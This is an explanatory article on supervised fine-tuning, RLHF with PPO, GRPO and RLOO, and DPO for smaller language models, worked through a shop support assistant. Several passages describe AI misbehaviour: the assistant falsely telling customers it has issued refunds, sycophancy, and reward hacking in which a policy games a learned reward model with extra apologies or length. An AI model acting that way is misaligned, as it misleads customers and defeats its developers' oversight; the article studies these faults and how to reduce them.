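# RLHF and DPO for smaller language models in products

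## What do supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning each do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning are two ways to train a language model further after its initial training to predict text. In SFT, developers supply example answers, and training makes the model more likely to write those answers and similar ones. In preference tuning, they supply judgements about answers, most often pairs in which someone has marked one answer as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train a second model that scores answers, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. A product team usually starts with SFT and then decides whether preference tuning is worth the extra data and work.

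### Smaller language models

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and every kind of training described here moves probability from some answers to others.

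The distribution depends on the model's parameters, its "learned numerical weights" (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card (GPU). Compressing them to four bits each reduces that to about 4 gigabytes.

No agreed line separates small models from large ones. According to *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026), published definitions either set the upper bound at roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters or require that the model run with tolerable delay on consumer hardware. Here, a smaller model is one with up to about 15 billion parameters that a product team can fine-tune and serve on a few GPUs.

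The obvious reason to choose a smaller model is that it takes fewer resources to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, puts a 7-billion-parameter model at 10 to 30 times more efficient to serve than one of 70 to 175 billion, counting delay, energy and arithmetic, and puts fine-tuning at a few GPU-hours. Because it is a position paper in favour of small models, the range is best read as an order of magnitude. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) gives timings for models that pick out relations between entities in a text. Models with 3 billion parameters take about 45 milliseconds per extraction on one gaming GPU, and a 360-million-parameter model takes an estimated 120 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A support reply of several sentences takes longer because the output is longer.

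A model on the team's own hardware also sends no customer data to an outside provider, although logs, disks and telemetry can still leak it. Some small models run on the user's device. *As We May Search* (2026) lists Gemini Nano, which summarizes text inside the Chrome browser, and the models behind Apple Intelligence. The team's model file also stays the same until the team changes it, whereas providers of large models retire and replace versions, so an institution that has checked one version's behaviour has to check again. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant for questions about university policy, which university developers built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 partly for this reason. The paper concedes that large models reason better and hold more knowledge of the world.

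### How supervised fine-tuning works

A base model, which has only been pretrained on huge collections of text, continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book uses the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model answers that the capital is Paris.

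To get there, developers collect prompts with good answers and minimize a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing them. Write x for a prompt, y for its example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to that answer. The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the example answer:

loss = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

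If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.36 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.02. If training raises all three probabilities to 0.9, the product rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.32. At each step, the training software calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss over a batch of examples, then shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

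SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but developers leave out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write replies and not customers' questions. They also use a lower learning rate to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. The RLHF Book gives peak learning rates of 0.0003 for pretraining the open model OLMo 2 and 0.00001 for its SFT. In the book's exercise with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the base model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred steps of SFT it gives short answers that stop where they should. Rijo (2026), in *Supervised fine-tuning*, says that a few thousand curated examples are usually enough to make a base model behave like an assistant. In the documentation for its hosted service, OpenAI suggests starting with about 50.

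Updating all 8 billion parameters takes several times the memory that running the model takes, because the software must store extra values for each one, so most small teams have reason to use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. A typical weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many. The resulting adapter takes up only megabytes, so a team can keep several for one base model. LoRA works for both SFT and preference tuning.

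### A shop's support assistant

An online shop might build a support assistant on an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Alignment is the work of fitting a model's behaviour to stated goals, which here are fairly mundane. The assistant should keep the shop's tone, stick to orders, deliveries and returns, and say so when an order record is missing. It should refuse to help a customer use a stolen card but help one who wants to report a stolen card. Refusing both would be over-refusal. The assistant should also avoid sycophancy, which Lambert defines in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as over-agreeing with a user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even when that makes the answer less truthful. For example, a sycophantic assistant might agree with a customer who insists that the 30-day return window is 90 days.

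The team fine-tunes the model on 3,000 past conversations that its human agents handled well. The fine-tuned model has the right tone and states the return policy correctly, but it also writes "I've refunded your order" to customers who have not received a refund. It copied this sentence from the human agents, who had the authority to grant refunds and told customers when they had done so. The assistant can only read the order record and open a ticket for staff.

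The team should clean those conversations first, which may fix much of the problem. Some of it may remain because of how the training loss works and because the web text used in pretraining has many examples of shop staff granting refunds.

### What imitation leaves out

The SFT loss has no term for bad answers. It maximizes the likelihood of the observed answer and ignores every other plausible one, as *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Because probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of the example's next token lowers the total probability of the other tokens, but the developers don't control which ones become less likely.

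Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed the consequence in *ORPO* by fine-tuning a model of 350 million parameters on a public dataset of dialogues in which people had marked one of two answers as better. They trained the model only on the better answers but also tracked the probability of the worse ones. Both probabilities rose together, and the worse answers sometimes became more probable than the better ones. Part of that rise is welcome, because the model was learning to write dialogue and both kinds of answer are dialogue, but no clear gap opened between them. This was a pilot study on one small model, but a larger model trains on the same loss. In the shop's case, a reply that grants a refund and a reply that opens a ticket share an apology, an order number and most of their wording, so training the model to write one partly trains it to write the other.

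The loss also gives every token of the example the same weight. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. In a support reply of 50 tokens, "I can refund this" and "I can't refund this" may differ by a single token, which counts no more toward the loss than the one that separates "sorry" from "apologies". Weak examples also get the same weight as strong ones, so a careless reply among the 3,000 conversations influences the model as much as the best one.

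SFT also needs someone who can write the ideal answer, and training aims at the level of those examples. Preference tuning needs only a judgement of which answer is better. Lambert describes a core intuition behind preference data, which is that people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer doesn't have to be correct, as long as it is better than the alternative. A model can therefore surpass its examples. The labelers Stiennon and colleagues hired preferred summaries from models trained on comparisons to the human-written summaries in the dataset.

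SFT can make a model less likely to admit that it doesn't know something. Conventional SFT makes the model complete every response and gives it no way to express uncertainty, according to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). For example, a human agent who wrote "your parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday" had the tracking page open. If the training prompt leaves out that page, the model learns to name a day whether or not it has the information. Ren's thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also treats worse hallucination (invented or unsupported statements) after SFT as a common observation, but it offers its explanation only as a hypothesis. A team can reduce the problem by putting the tracking page in the prompt and writing training examples that say "I can't see that".

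Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which SFT on a small, well-filtered set of examples was enough to build a helpful assistant. The case for adding preference comparisons is strongest when a model still has a fault after training on good examples.

### Learning from comparisons

For the refund fault, the shop's team can write preference pairs like this one or collect them from the model's own output. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected.

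| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The return policy, the order record (kettle, $49, delivered 12 days ago), and the customer's message: "It arrived with a crack in the lid. I want my money back." |
| Chosen answer | "I'm sorry the kettle arrived cracked. You're within the 30-day window, so I've opened a refund request for our returns team. They make the decision and will email you within two working days." |
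| Rejected answer | "I'm sorry the kettle arrived cracked. You're within the 30-day window, so I've refunded your $49. You'll see the money in your account within two working days." |

Both answers are polite, about equally long and right about the policy. They differ only in who grants the refund, so the comparison provides little information about anything else. Training on the pair raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In Ren's analysis, DPO differs from SFT mainly because it explicitly pushes the model away from the rejected answer.

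Preference tuning borrows some terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is usually the complete answer, so the policy is the model being trained, which assigns probabilities to possible answers. RLHF therefore rewards the answer as a whole, whereas SFT computes a loss for each token and adds them up.

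The reference model is a frozen copy of the model as it stood when preference tuning began, usually the SFT model. Both RLHF and DPO restrain how far the policy moves from the reference, because otherwise it could lose useful abilities or drift into strange text. RLHF does this with a KL penalty. With LoRA, the reference model can take almost no extra memory, because switching off the new adapter gives back the starting model.

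Training is offline if it uses a fixed set of answers, and online if the current policy keeps writing new answers that a person or a model scores. DPO in its original form is offline. As Türkoğlu notes, it generates no new answers during fine-tuning, which removes much of the work. RLHF's reinforcement learning stage is online, but projects mix the two. Stiennon and colleagues collected human judgements offline, sending their labelers large batches of summary pairs and retraining between batches. Their policy trained online, writing new summaries throughout its training for the reward model to score. The distinction matters to the shop because a model changes as it trains, so pairs collected from last month's version, or from a different model, may concern mistakes that the current version no longer makes.

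### From three steps to many specialists

SFT and preference tuning are both part of post-training, which turns a base model into a useful one. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk given at Cornell University in November, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022 as the canonical recipe: SFT on human demonstrations, training a reward model on human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. By Lambert's account, SFT used about 10,000 examples, the reward model 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning 31,000 prompts. In 2024, the open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then added a short run of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning of that kind central to its recipe. In 2026,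 beginning with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, several developers have trained many specialist models and merged them into one by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce its teachers' outputs. Lambert thinks recipes have changed more in the last year than in the three years before it.

Many of these newer methods are for mathematics, coding and long tasks with tools. The shop's problems are mostly with tone and judgement, which a program can check only in part, so the InstructGPT recipe is a closer fit, with DPO as a simpler substitute for its last two steps. InstructGPT's results are also encouraging for small models in support work. Türkoğlu reports that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and rated InstructGPT better at answering as a customer assistant. But GPT-3 had gone through neither SFT nor RLHF, so the comparison doesn't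 show how much each contributed.

Most of these recipes still use SFT as an early step, and skipping it can harm the model. Rijo reports that when Meta's content moderation team applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, the models became much worse at following instructions. Starting from SFT made training more stable, but the models invented more facts.

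## How does RLHF train a small model?

After SFT, RLHF fits a reward model to people's comparisons of the SFT model's answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to score well on that reward model.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Because sampling is random, the same prompt gives different answers each time. For the customer with the cracked kettle, the shop's SFT model might write four replies. One opens a refund request, one claims to have paid the refund, one asks for a photo, and one only recites the return policy. A staff member ranks them from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so ranking collects comparisons faster than showing people one pair at a time. For this reason, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers per prompt in *Training language models to follow instructions with human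 feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, though, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step.

Developers usually build a reward model by copying a language model and replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes a prompt x and a complete answer y, and its output at the last token is the answer's score, r(x, y).

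People have supplied comparisons and not scores, so training needs a formula that links the two. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a strength p and that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

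where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model implies a 69% chance that a person prefers the first. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 imply the same 69%, because only the difference counts. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero.

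The loss for one comparison is the negative log of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.37 if the person preferred the first answer and 1.17 if they preferred the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores more than twice as hard, because the size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the answer the person rejected (0.69 rather than 0.31). According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

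Disagreement between people limits how accurate a reward model can be. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. The shop's staff would probably agree more often than this on who may grant a refund, because that is written policy, and less often on tone.

### Reward minus a penalty

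With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, here the SFT model. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which measures how much more probable each answer has become since training began. Maximizing this is the same as giving every answer a reduced reward:

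R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose beta is 0.05. A good reply with a reward of 2.0 and a log-probability ratio of 6 has a net reward of 2.0 − 0.05 × 6 = 1.7. Another reply gets a reward of 2.6 because of a weakness in the reward model, perhaps by apologizing five times and promising a refund by tonight. Its ratio is 30, so its net reward is only 2.6 − 0.05 × 30 = 1.1. A ratio of 6 means the reply is about 400 times more probable than under the SFT model, while 30 means about ten trillion times. With a smaller beta, the ranking can reverse. The two replies tie at 0.025, and at 0.01 the gamed reply is ahead by 2.3 to 1.94.

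The penalty lowers the score of any text that the SFT model would rarely write, whether or not that text games the reward model. The reward model has had the least training on such text, but a rare answer can still be good. If the SFT model almost always writes "I've refunded your order", a high beta makes it harder for the policy to learn to write "I've opened a refund request". But *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) warns that optimizing a reward model without any penalty, which means a beta of zero, makes the policy's text less coherent.

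### One PPO update

The software can't train the policy on this objective as it does on the SFT loss. The reward model scores finished text, and each token in that text came from a random draw, so there is no direct way to calculate how a small change in a parameter would alter the score. Reinforcement learning instead makes the sampled answers more or less probable depending on how well they scored. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which one update goes like this:

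1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The software adds this score at the last token and subtracts a share of the KL penalty at every token.
3. A value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that did come minus this prediction. If the value model predicted 1.2 and the answer went on to earn 1.7, the advantage is +0.5.
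4. The software raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, within limits.
5. It also adjusts the value model to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that came.

The limits in step 4 are called clipping. Write ρ for a token's new probability divided by its recorded one, and A for its advantage. PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

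where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the token "opened" had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage. Once its probability passes 0.36, the objective goes flat and this batch pushes it no further. If "refunded" had a probability of 0.40 and a negative advantage, the push stops at 0.32. Clipping only blocks movement in the direction that the advantage favours, so a token that has drifted the wrong way still gets the full correction. Lambert describes one to four such steps per batch as common practice, after which the policy writes new answers. Clipping therefore limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole run.

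As Ahmadian and colleagues point out, a PPO run can need four models in memory at once:

| Model | What it does in the run | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers, and goes into the product afterwards | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the SFT probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | No |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes |

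Software usually caps the length of answers, which often causes trouble because a reward model gives unpredictable scores to answers cut off by the cap. Lambert suggests scoring only answers that reach their natural end and giving the others a fixed penalty.

### Comparing answers within a group

The value model reduces noise by providing a baseline. Without one, a mediocre answer to an easy prompt might get more reward than an excellent answer to a hard one, and training would reinforce the mediocre one. Researchers designed PPO for systems that start from random behaviour, where the noise is severe. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that an SFT model is a much easier starting point because it already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their runs with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, PPO learned about as well without clipping, which had been active less than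 5% of the time. Reward was also highest at the setting that relied least on the value model's predictions.

A cheaper baseline is to have the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compare them with one another. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the others in its group. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For four replies to the kettle customer, the results might be:

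| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | +0.93 | +1.4 |
| 1.1 | +0.13 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.13 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.93 | −1.4 |

GRPO and RLOO give every token in an answer the same advantage, so neither estimates how much each token contributed to the reward. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, whereas RLOO subtracts it from the reward before computing the advantage.

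Dividing by the standard deviation can turn noise in a learned reward into a large advantage. If four nearly identical replies score 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, GRPO gives the top one an advantage of +1.4, as large as in the table, for a gap that is almost certainly noise. RLOO would give it about +0.01. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips the division and is therefore equivalent to RLOO apart from a constant factor. For a shop whose reward model will often score four similar polite replies, RLOO or Dr. GRPO seems the safer default.

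The simpler methods outperformed PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests of Llama and Pythia models on a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset. Plain policy-gradient training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO also beat PPO throughout. PPO is sensitive to its settings, so more tuning might narrow the gap, but a small team is unlikely to do that extra tuning.

### InstructGPT and what has changed since

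InstructGPT is still the clearest published example of all three stages. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. SFT used nearly 13,000 prompts with example answers. For the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. The PPO prompts came from customers and needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

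Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used 6-billion-parameter reward models for all of them, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The smallest policy therefore learned from a reward model more than four times its size. A product team can do the same without slowing responses to customers, because the reward model runs only during training.

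Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the far larger GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT models to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But the small model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although the larger PPO models were more truthful than GPT-3. PPO also lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Raising beta never fully reversed this loss. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the updates worked better, but scores on a few tests still didn't fully recover.

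Since then the reinforcement learning stage has become simpler. Group comparisons often replace the value model. Early systems adjusted beta during training to hit a target KL, but most current ones keep it fixed. Work on mathematics and coding, where a program checks the answer, often drops the KL penalty. The shop should keep the penalty when the reward comes from a learned model, because it is much easier for a policy to raise a learned score without improving the answer than to get a wrong result past a correct arithmetic check.

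### Over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized too far against a learned reward model. Having people judge answers throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model to see whether they had improved.

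The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to each setup. The peak comes where log d = a/b − 1. To see how sensitive this is, take made-up constants of a = 1 and b = 0.5. The gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL distance of about 7. If b falls to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves out to a distance of about 20.

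In the experiments, proxy size hardly affected a, but larger proxies had a smaller b, so their policies could train for longer and ended up better. More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that some of OpenAI's internal results disagreed. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but repeating the same comparisons four times gave none.

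In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the reward model than the 1.2-billion one did, and both peaked at almost the same KL distance. A small policy therefore has more to gain, and it did not over-optimize sooner there. At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with the KL penalty had no better gold scores than runs without it, so the penalty acted much like stopping earlier. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings, but it still gives a team good reason not to rely on a well-chosen beta alone to prevent over-optimization.

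### Reward models that a product team can run

A newer experiment used reward models closer to what the shop could afford. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They mainly used best-of-N selection rather than training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter model generated up to 8,192 answers, and the proxy picked the one it scored highest. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

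Growth under this formula is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 brings about 41% of the improvement from going from 600 to 300,000. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the strongly diminishing returns are more certain than the exact curve. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. But each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so 600 comparisons covered only two prompts. A shop that spreads 600 comparisons over 600 customer messages would have much more varied data, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

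The theory behind the curve also concerns how far to optimize. Aouad and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL distance the policy may move, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the log term, moving further can't raise this limit, and the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful distance by only about 2.3. The shop can't calculate its own KL limit from this formula, because it doesn't know p, and because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. A team with little data should stop training early.

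Reinforcement learning runs also give reason for care with small reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used the same RLHF recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while with the largest, answer length stayed much more stable and the policy did better on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) reports that models with only 400 million parameters were competitive with ones over 175 times larger at judging reasoning and safety, but struggled with conversation, which is most of what a support assistant does.

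Size is a poor guide to quality among small reward models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared reward models built on different language models and found that scores differed by up to about 14% between models of similar size on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. On the harder *RewardBench 2* (2025), two 8-billion-parameter reward models from Skywork score 78.4 and 73.1 overall, but only 50.0 and 42.5 in their weakest categories. Top models struggled most with instruction following, mathematics and factual accuracy. A higher benchmark score also doesn't reliably produce a better policy, as *Nemotron-Cascade* found with the original RewardBench. The shop would learn more by setting aside a few hundred of its own comparisons, including some where the longer or more apologetic reply is worse, and checking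 how often a candidate reward model agrees with its staff.

### Remedies

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. The team saves copies of the policy at intervals during training, and staff compare each copy's answers with the SFT model's without knowing which is which. The team then ships the copy that staff like best. It can't choose by the reward model's score, because that score usually keeps rising after quality starts to fall. Average answer length is also an easy warning sign to track, given what happened with the 7-billion-parameter reward model.

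Another option is a reward ensemble, in which the team trains several reward models from different random starting points and uses the lowest of their scores, or subtracts an amount that grows the more their scores differ. A reply that exploits a quirk of one model is less likely to get a high score. Earlier work cited by Aouad and colleagues found that ensembles reduce this kind of gaming but don't eliminate it. One likely reason is that models trained on the same comparisons have the same flaws. If staff tended to choose the longer reply, every model in the ensemble will have learned to favour length.

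Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the cause of over-optimization more directly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the problem to training the reward model on the SFT model's answers, then using it to score a policy whose answers become less and less like them. Its analysis suggests that even unlimited comparisons of SFT answers might not lead to the best policy. The team can instead sample answers from the current policy, have staff compare them and retrain the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did for a small part of their data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such rounds slow over-optimization but bring smaller gains each time.

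The 2025 paper also describes a way to make the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers without collecting new labels. Policies trained this way reached a higher final reward than those trained with standard PPO. The method could reduce the amount of labelling the shop needs between rounds. But if the policy starts writing something that no comparison covers, such as an offer to send a courier for the broken kettle, staff will still have to label some examples.

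## How does DPO work without a reward model, and where does it fail?

DPO needs no reward model because the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the KL-penalized objective of RLHF, under which each reward function has one best policy, and uses this fact to turn the loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the policy. But this loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of the two answers in a pair, so it can decrease even as the model becomes less likely to write the preferred one.

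### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation takes four steps, starting with the best policy for a given reward. For each prompt, RLHF maximizes the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's answers. The policy that does this multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

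Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging gives log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). The policy can't change the first term, and the KL distance is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other policy does better than π*.

Suppose the shop's assistant could send the customer with the cracked kettle only three replies. With beta at 0.1, Z(x) is 3.09 and the best policy looks like this:

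| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've refunded your $49" | 0.60 | 0.0 | 0.19 |
| "I've opened a refund request" | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Asks for a photo | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

With real answers, nobody can calculate Z(x). A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ different replies of 50 tokens.

The second step solves the same equation for the reward:

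r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The third step substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one reply is preferred to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. In the fourth step, β log Z(x) cancels in the subtraction because Z(x) depends only on the prompt and is the same for both replies. In the example, β log[π*/π_ref] is −0.113 for the first reply and 0.087 for the second. Both are 0.113 below the true rewards, but the difference between them is still 0.2.

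DPO then puts the policy in training, π, in place of π*. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])

DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with the separate model's score replaced by an implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this implicit reward can represent any reward function, apart from a shift that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

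In theory, then, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data determine the reward of every possible answer. A real dataset usually has only two answers per prompt, so it doesn't determine the rewards of any others.

The software needs only the log-probabilities of the two answers under the policy and the reference model. The reference values never change, so a team can calculate them once and store them. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this halves peak memory compared with running both models together.

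### What one update does

The gradient of the loss, which training follows downhill, is

gradient = −β × σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)) × [∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x)]

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises an answer's log-probability fastest. An update therefore pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down. As in reward-model training, the σ term weights each pair by the probability given to the wrong preference, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly push at all. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight, the model's text could degenerate.

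The table follows one pair with beta at 0.1. It shows changes in log-probability since the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical.

| Change in chosen answer | Change in rejected answer | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −2 | +3 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

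If training changes the log-probability of the chosen answer by +2 and that of the rejected answer by −3, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The chosen answer becomes about 7 times more likely and the rejected one about 20 times less likely, which is what the team wanted. Changes of −4 and −9 give the same margin, loss and weight, but the chosen answer becomes about 55 times less likely than before training.

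### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement occurs when training lowers both the loss and the probability of the chosen answer. The lost probability has to go to other answers. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 under the reference model. The only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 brings the DPO loss to zero, although the first answer has become less likely. The third answer, which nobody had judged, gained the probability. For the shop, that answer might be a harmless request for a photo or a promise of a free replacement.

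Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern in code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. During DPO, the average log-probability of every type of answer they tracked fell, including the chosen ones, even when SFT had come first. The probability moved to the output that was already most likely. This shift may lead to better answers than the chosen one if they exist, but it gains nothing if the chosen answer is already correct. On code correctness, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 27.0% of test problems after SFT and 25.8% after SFT and DPO.

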